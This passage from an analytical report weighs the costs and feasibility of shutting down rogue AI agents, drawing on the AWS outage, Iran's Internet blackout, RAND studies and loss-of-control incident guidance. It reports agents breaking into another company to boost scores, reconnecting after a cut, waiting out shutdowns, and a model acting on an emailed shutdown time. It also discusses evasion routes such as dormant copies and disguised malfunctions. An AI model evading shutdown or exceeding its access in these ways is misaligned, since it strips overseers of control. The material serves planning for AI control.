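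Parametrix lists the payment app Venmo, the share-trading app Robinhood, Lyft, Zoom, Snapchat and McDonald's among those affected. Amazon's own store and its Alexa assistant also had problems, according to DW. In Britain, the tax authority's online services failed, and ITPro reports that its phone lines then became so busy that it asked people with less urgent business to call later. A fallback such as a phone line may be overwhelmed when all customers need it at once.

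Dollar estimates of the outage's cost leave out some of the most serious effects, such as any delays in diagnosis. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) quotes a digital chief at one hospital trust, who said that at least ten NHS sites had lost systems supplied by Oracle and gone back to paper records. The digital chief thought this had probably affected patient care, and staff later had to type the paper records back in. The digital chief also said that some of the disruption may have had another cause, and NHS England said national services were unaffected.

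### How the cost grows with time

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model what an outage costs one customer. Write *a* for the loss per hour with no backup plan, *T* for the length of the outage and *V* for the time the customer needs to get back to normal once the service returns. They assume that the loss falls steadily to zero during recovery, so on average the customer loses half as much per hour then. Without a backup plan the loss is

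*a* × *T* + *a* × *V* / 2

A backup plan that starts after *U* hours and leaves a share *b* of the loss changes this to

*a* × [*T* − (1 − *b*) × (*T* − *U*)] + *a* × *b* × *V* / 2

A hypothetical firm loses £10,000 an hour during a six-hour outage and then needs twelve hours to recover. Without a backup, it loses £60,000 during the outage and another £60,000 during recovery. A backup that starts after two hours and halves the loss from then on cuts the total from £120,000 to £70,000.

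Recovery costs this firm £60,000 however short the outage is, so responders who restart a service too early and have to cut it off again impose that cost twice. Two three-hour cuts would cost the firm £180,000, compared with £120,000 for a single six-hour cut. The model uses the same recovery time for every outage, which probably understates the cost of long cuts, since at AWS more leases expired the longer DynamoDB was unavailable.

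### How a planned cut would differ

Responders planning a shutdown could choose the hour and warn people. The Digital Health News source said of a hospital outage, "If you know it'll be an hour, you can plan around it". Responders could also shut systems down in a safe order. Perez points out that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut it down in stages. For a service that must not stop, Lu recommends having a trusted replacement take over before responders shut the agent down.

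Warning people before a shutdown is much safer if the agent is reactive. An email telling every hospital about a cut at noon might also reach an agent that reads somebody's inbox. Nina would use the morning to prepare, while Tom would carry on playing until noon. If people are confident that an agent is reactive, they can make the cut with less harm to bystanders and a better chance of success. They need to be quite sure, though, because Claude Opus 4 acted on an emailed shutdown time in Anthropic's test.

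Sparing particular systems is hard because some organizations depend on AWS only through their suppliers. The NHS sites were using Oracle software, some of which Oracle ran on AWS, so a list of AWS's customers would have included Oracle but not the hospitals. Another NHS supplier lost its customer help portal because the company that makes the portal software depended on AWS. A shutdown also can't be timed to suit every country. The outage began overnight in the United States, which Parametrix says reduced the losses there, but it was 7:48 on a Monday morning in London.

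Many customers' backup plans also assume a smaller failure than a deliberate cut might cause. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) observes that designs often allow for trouble inside one region but not for a region so unstable that customers have to leave it. In 2026 drone strikes hit or landed near AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and significantly impaired two of the separate zones in the Emirates region. Lopez and Nkameni recall a 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud, where some customers lost backups that were stored in the building that burned.

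The biggest difference between the outage and a deliberate cut is duration. AWS restored service as fast as it could. A deliberate cut has to last until people are satisfied that the agent will not resume, and OpenAI took ten days in July 2026 just to find every place where its model was running. Parametrix counts about ten hours of serious disruption in October 2025, which works out to losses of $50 million to $64 million an hour for US companies. A week at that rate would cost them between $8 billion and $11 billion. Backup plans would lower the figure, and a cut that also stopped machines already running would raise it.

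### When a cut is worth its cost

Unlike the calculation for a single company that depends on its agent, a rule for coarse shutdowns has to allow for cuts that fail and for losses to bystanders. Write *p* for the chance that serious harm will follow without a cut, *q* for the chance that the cut prevents it, *H* for the size of the harm and *C* for the collateral cost. People should cut when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

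or, dividing by *q* × *H*, when

*p* > *C* / (*q* × *H*)

As an illustration, put *C* at $0.5 billion, the bottom of Parametrix's range, and *H* at an invented $10 billion. If the cut has a 90% chance of working, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.9 × 10), or about 5.6%. If it has only a 50% chance, the threshold is 10%. The other rows show how quickly a higher collateral cost raises it:

| Collateral cost (illustrative) | Threshold for *p* if *q* is 0.9 | Threshold for *p* if *q* is 0.5 |
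|---|---|---|
| $0.05 billion (short, with warning) | 0.6% | 1% |
| $0.5 billion (like October 2025) | 5.6% | 10% |
| $2 billion | 22% | 40% |
| $8 billion (a week at the October rate) | 89% | Never |

Responders can often tell a vague suspicion from a probable disaster in the first hour of an incident, and applying the rule mostly depends on that distinction, though nobody can tell a 6% risk from a 10% risk that early. On these figures, a shutdown of a few hours is justified on fairly weak evidence, while a week-long shutdown requires near certainty. Responders could therefore start with a short shutdown and extend it only if they find more evidence, although each restart adds a recovery cost.

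Responders can easily overestimate *q* because a large shutdown feels decisive. If the agent also runs in a second region, shutting down the first may achieve almost nothing, however much it costs. Responders should find out where the agent is running before they debate whether half a billion dollars is too much to pay.

A low threshold also means many false alarms. If people cut whenever the risk reached 5.6%, up to 17 of every 18 cuts would be unnecessary. Each decision would have been reasonable, but customers would soon demand that the cuts stop, and after five unnecessary cuts in a row, responders might hesitate to make a sixth. Perez argues that a law on stopping AI must weigh the risk of stopping too much together with the risk of stopping too little. Under this rule, the balance depends heavily on how much harm the stop itself causes.

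### Targeted stops first, or one coarse cut

Usually there is a cheaper option than cutting off a region, which is to end the one run or close the one account. Suppose a targeted stop costs bystanders almost nothing and works with probability *s*. If it fails, people make the coarse cut after all, but by then the chance that the cut prevents the harm may have fallen from *q* to *q′*. The expected cost of cutting at once is

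*C* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *H*

and the expected cost of trying the targeted stop first is

(1 − *s*) × [*C* + *p* × (1 − *q′*) × *H*]

If the delay does not help the agent, *q′* equals *q*, and the second cost is the first multiplied by 1 − *s*. Trying the targeted stop first then always gives the lower cost, even if it has only a small chance of working. This is the main reason a coarse shutdown should seldom be the first choice against a reactive agent. Nina would use the delay to move her things next door, so *q′* could be far below *q* in her case.

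But a reactive agent also gains from a failed attempt, because the next route it finds may lead outside the systems that people can cut. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about two days after the company closed one route and restarted their tasks. With the same illustrative figures and *p* at 50%, cutting at once has an expected cost of $1 billion.

| Chance that the targeted stop works | Expected cost if the later cut still works 90% of the time | Expected cost if it works only 50% of the time | Lowest *q′* at which trying first is no worse |
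|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | 10% |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 70% |
| 20% | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 85% |

A targeted stop that is likely to work is worth trying even if its failure would leave the later coarse cut with little chance of working, but an unlikely one is worth trying only if failure would barely reduce that chance. The calculation assumes people notice when the targeted stop has failed. If they wrongly believe the agent is gone, they will not make the coarse cut, so somebody has to check whether the agent is still running.

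Repeated attempts to stop an agent are riskier than a single one, because each failure gives the agent another chance to find a route that nobody can close. If that chance is 10% per failure, the probability that the agent has found such a route is 19% after two failures and 52% after seven. This is a reason to close every known route together, as Hugging Face did on 13 July, and to agree in advance how many targeted stops to try before escalating.

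US government guidance takes a middle course. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, published ten voluntary practices with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents reached and rebuild compromised systems. They should restart only after checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* says the extent of the pause depends on how serious the incident is. Pausing similar agents deals with a fault in the model they share, and it causes much less disruption than shutting down the data centre.

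AWS followed similar reasoning after its own outage. The updating program had failed in one region, but every region ran the same software, so AWS switched the program off worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Targeted stops work best when people know which machines and accounts the agent is using, and when the harm builds slowly enough to allow a second attempt. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is plenty of warning if a person must approve each step. But an agent working alone may take four steps in under a minute, and then only an automatic stop could act in time.

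A broad shutdown should come first when there may be no time for a second attempt. Knight Capital's software, for example, would have justified disconnecting everything within the first minute. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services. These are practitioners' opinions, not test results, but the July attack on Hugging Face supports them. If an agent has already evaded one targeted stop and nobody knows how, a second is unlikely to work.

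A coarse cut is also a sensible first choice when it would affect few bystanders. No customer was using the research models that OpenAI shut down in late July, so *C* was small and even a modest suspicion would have justified the shutdown. Companies can keep *C* small by running risky tests on machines that nobody else depends on. An agent under test should not be in the same building as a hospital's records, or at least not behind the same switch. Companies lose this option once an agent has spread through ordinary networks, where cutting it off could mean disconnecting a country or, in the case RAND has studied, the world.

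## RAND's study of shutting down the global Internet

In November 2025, RAND, an American public policy research organisation, published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The paper assesses ways to stop an AI that runs in many countries, or soon will, and is about to do catastrophic harm. Such an AI might control important systems, keep running without human maintenance, and have goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. Vermeer told Vox that when such scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper works out what would have to be true for three of these options to succeed.

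He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out quickly by itself, which excludes cutting the power to particular data centres. The first is to shut down the Internet, so that the AI's copies can no longer spread or coordinate. The second is to set off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse might damage the AI's hardware but which could also provoke nuclear retaliation. The third, which remains speculative, is to use specialised AI tools to hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power.

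### Three ways to disconnect the Internet

The Internet has no central switch. It joins roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, which tell one another which addresses they can reach. Vermeer considers disrupting these announcements, disabling the top level of the DNS directory, and disconnecting the buildings and cables that carry most of the traffic:

| What people would cut | Who controls it | What could still work |
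|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Large backbone companies, mostly outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| Top level of the DNS directory | 12 organisations, nine of them American | Stored copies of the directory for about a day, and numerical addresses after that |
| Exchange buildings and undersea cables | Owners of more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

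The number of owners is a serious obstacle. To stop routing, the US government would need to control nearly all the backbone companies at once, and no official list of them exists. If it controlled only the American ones, it might cut the United States off from the rest of the world but leave other countries connected to each other. The directory looks easier to shut down because the three operators outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries.

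Disconnecting the cables and buildings would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost every country would have to agree. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect the whole Internet this way in time. A partial cut looks more feasible, since disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of Internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in one county in northern Virginia.

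The other obstacle is that networks have spare routes and automatically look for one when a path fails. Monitoring systems might also reverse a sudden mass withdrawal of routes before it took full effect. So traffic can get around many cuts without help from the AI, which would benefit even software as simple as the Morris worm.

The shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces, and power and water systems. Vermeer expects massive economic harm unless countries have prepared, and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services fail and for how long. He concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective answer, even if the threat is clear and governments accept the damage. His analysis is preliminary, and nobody can test it at full scale. But the network's many owners and spare routes would hinder a shutdown however capable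 the AI was.

### What changes if the AI is reactive

Vermeer's scenario is difficult mainly because the AI is already everywhere. Nina would have arranged that on purpose. A reactive agent would spread that widely only through unplanned routes, such as backups, downloads of an open-weight model, or copies it made to finish its work sooner. The Morris worm helps illustrate this kind of unplanned spread.

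Most of those routes do not require disconnecting the whole Internet. If a company's own software made the copies, the company should have a record of where they are and can stop them there. If thousands of people downloaded a faulty model, their agents are doing unrelated jobs and do not depend on one another. Disconnecting them would not repair the fault, and it would keep their owners from being warned about it. A self-replicating agent on household devices comes closest to Vermeer's scenario, because nobody has a list of its copies.

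An agent's failure to anticipate a shutdown helps the responders only with some kinds of cut. Vermeer doubts that losing the directory would stop a clever AI, which could use numerical addresses instead. An agent that anticipated the loss would have saved a list of them. A reactive agent would start collecting them only after the first lookups failed, but it would have nearly the same opportunity, because stored copies of the directory would expire gradually over about a day and it could collect many addresses while some lookups still worked.

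Vermeer worries that a capable AI could set up new routes through machines it controls. A reactive agent would not have prepared such routes before a sudden loss of routing. It would have to build them after losing contact with most of the machines it needed, which is much harder than building them in advance.

A partial cut would also slow copying far more than it would slow communication. A 100-gigabyte model takes a little over two hours to send at 100 megabits a second, but more than nine days at 1 megabit a second. A short text message arrives almost at once at either speed. Reducing the capacity of links between continents could therefore greatly lengthen the doubling time in the regrowth formula, but existing copies could still coordinate. Within a country or a building, where connections might still run at full speed, the copies could multiply as before.

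### Copies that keep running and responders who cannot talk

Vermeer stresses that every version of an Internet shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. An agent that relies on a model in a distant data centre would stop when it lost its connection, but a copy with its own model would keep running. On a hospital's server, for instance, it could go on altering records while the hospital could not ask outside experts for help.

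Some copies might wait through an Internet shutdown and resume when the connection returns. When Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, a few of them decided to wait for the service to recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls the step between containing an AI and reopening the systems "threat neutralization". Skipping this step would restore the conditions that existed before the shutdown.

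Responders would have to do that work without the Internet, so they could not send software fixes in the usual way, collect logs from remote machines or check whether other sites had found the same thing. The administrators who fought the Morris worm had similar trouble when they disconnected, and they had far fewer machines to repair.

This loss matters more when the agent is reactive. Copies that each pursued their own task might never have coordinated, so isolating them from one another would barely hinder them, but the people removing them depend on coordination and would lose most of it. An organised group of copies that anticipated shutdown would be harder to disconnect, but it would also be hindered more if the disconnection worked.

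### Iran's shutdown as a check on scale

Iran's government cut off Internet access in a country of about 90 million people for much of 2026, though no government has ever shut down the whole Internet. The shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests that ended in a crackdown in which thousands of people died. Access was starting to return when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the government then imposed a blackout that lasted until 26 May.

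In the January cut, Iran's traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour as the major providers dropped off the network, and was effectively zero less than two hours later, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*. Divided ownership is therefore not much of an obstacle to a national shutdown if the government can give orders to the main providers. A worldwide shutdown could in principle consist of many national ones, but every government would have to take part, and countries whose governments refused could stay connected to one another.

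Reports on Iran's Internet shutdown differ on whether $80 million a day was the indirect cost or the total. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) cites Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, who put the losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as large. Prinsloo, Solon and Newman, in *Iran restores limited internet connectivity in rare move to stem war losses*, also report indirect damage of up to $80 million a day. But in Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*, which cites Reuters, Kolahi's $80 million includes the direct losses. The full daily cost is therefore either about $80 million or as much as $120 million, depending on which account of Kolahi's estimate is correct.

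Even the lower figure may already include indirect losses. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), a fact-check by a digital rights group, cites a January statement by Iran's communications minister. He put the damage at 5 trillion tomans a day, or about $38 million, including side effects, and the damage to the core of the digital economy at a tenth of that. He added that the economy minister thought the true figure was higher. An outside estimate in Fox News' *Iran has repeatedly proved itself ‘untrustworthy’ in negotiations* is $1.56 million an hour, or about $37 million a day. That estimate is calculated from a standard model of how much output a country loses when its digital economy goes offline, not measured from actual losses.

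Factnameh's *What Is the Impact of Internet Shutdowns on Iran's Economy?* puts Iran's 2024 output at roughly $294 billion, or about $800 million a day. The shutdown therefore cost between 4% and 15% of the country's daily output. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion a day, so the same shares would be $12 billion to $45 billion a day.

A worldwide shutdown would probably cost more than that, because Iran did not lose all its networks. DW reports that most Iranians could still use state-controlled domestic networks during the wartime blackout. Shafaq News' *الظلام الرقمي" في إيران.. خسائر مليارية نتيجة انقطاع الإنترنت*, citing a report by Iran's Fars agency, says that 41 days offline prevented at least 246 million electronic payments. Iranians still made 12.66 billion that winter, only about 6% fewer than past growth suggested, and the war must explain part of the shortfall.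 A shutdown that also stopped domestic card payments would do much more harm. Iran's economy may also depend less on foreign online services than most rich economies do, since the government had already blocked many of them.

Even at $12 billion a day, a week's shutdown would cost $84 billion. If it had a one-in-ten chance of working, it would be justified under the rule for weighing a cut against its collateral cost only if the expected harm exceeded $840 billion. The harm in Vermeer's scenario would easily exceed that, but the harm caused by OpenAI's agents or Knight Capital's software came nowhere near it.

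Iran's government also struggled to keep the shutdown complete. Senior officials had SIM cards that reached the global Internet, and some people used Starlink satellite terminals. Prinsloo and colleagues report that in the seventh week of the wartime blackout, state-backed companies began selling a "pro internet" package to businesses that could prove they needed it. The government meant these exceptions for people, but an agent on a machine with such a connection could use it too. A reactive agent that has just lost its usual connection will be looking for another one like this. The pressure to grant exceptions also grows as losses mount.

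Reconnection was slow as well. The Los Angeles Times reported that, the day after the government restored access, one monitoring firm put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, but another put traffic at only 40%. Some online businesses had closed during the shutdown, and their customers and staff may never return.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer assumes that officials already know an AI is responsible. In a separate RAND project, he and three colleagues tested what people do when they don't know this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the project's two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

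The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way in other countries. Nobody knows who is behind it. After the participants discuss what to recommend, the story moves forward a week, and they learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have since spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

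During the first part, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including steps to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its help with a worldwide shutdown.

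An agent can benefit from this confusion without misleading anyone. During a week of argument over who is responsible, its copies would multiply by 128 if they doubled every day, or by about five if they doubled every three days.

Participants did find some measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres and disabling robots or vehicles would be narrower than shutting down the whole Internet.

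In every run, participants questioned whether the United States could shut down its robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. They wanted a list of what to unplug and a way to unplug it selectively. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the telephone and data network, so they could not trust ordinary communications to organise a shutdown.

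The exercise is better evidence of how people would decide whether to order a shutdown than of whether a shutdown would work. RAND wrote the scenario and told participants when the AI had spread, and nobody had to carry out a shutdown. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But some participants had held senior posts, and the group's difficulty with attribution is plausible, since governments often take weeks or months to attribute ordinary cyberattacks.

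### Accidents and adversaries

Participants also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its advice on a similar distinction. An incident is adversarial if an AI intentionally tries to undermine human control, and accidental if people lose control for other reasons, for example because many AI systems interact too quickly for anyone to supervise.

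For accidents, the paper recommends circuit-breakers, automatic stops that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown. Circuit-breakers work because breaking the connection ends a runaway interaction. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

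For adversaries, the paper recommends increasingly severe measures. People with the authority to do so order each measure and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. An adversary adapts, and may have hidden dormant copies on household devices to restart once the danger to it has passed. The only certain remedy the paper offers is to leave the affected networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. It describes either step as unlikely unless the damage is close to threatening humanity's survival.

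A reactive agent does not fit neatly into either group. OpenAI's agents broke into another company deliberately, but they did so to improve their scores and not to escape human control, which looks more like an accident by the paper's definition. Yet a circuit-breaker with a quick reset would have been the wrong response. OpenAI's brief shutdown in early July showed that breaking the connection did not remove the agents' reason to seek one. For such agents, it is more useful to ask whether they will resume the activity after a reset, which they can do without having planned to.

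If responders mistake an agent that anticipates shutdown for an accident, they cut it off briefly and then reconnect it, and the agent learns how they respond. They may also keep hospitals and banks offline for weeks if they mistake a real accident for an attack, even though the fault ended in the first second.

The paper acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would recognise the difference. The July incident suggests that they seldom could in the first hours, since METR's investigators needed days with the agents' records to work out what the attackers wanted. Those records included the agents' reasoning, which investigators would not have for a copy running on a stranger's television box. An agent that expected a response would have a reason to make its actions look like a malfunction, so the worst cases might be the hardest to recognise.

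A shutdown can start automatically and still require a deliberate decision to end it. The paper makes a related suggestion, that after a circuit-breaker trips, systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" until people have verified that the threat is gone. Responders could then shut systems down before investigating, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires for a single training run.

This works well when the shutdown is narrow enough to leave in place. A laboratory can keep one model offline for a month while it studies what happened. If the Internet were off, every extra day of investigation would cost billions of dollars, and investigators would have to examine machines around the world without a network to reach them. According to the paper, automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much damage.
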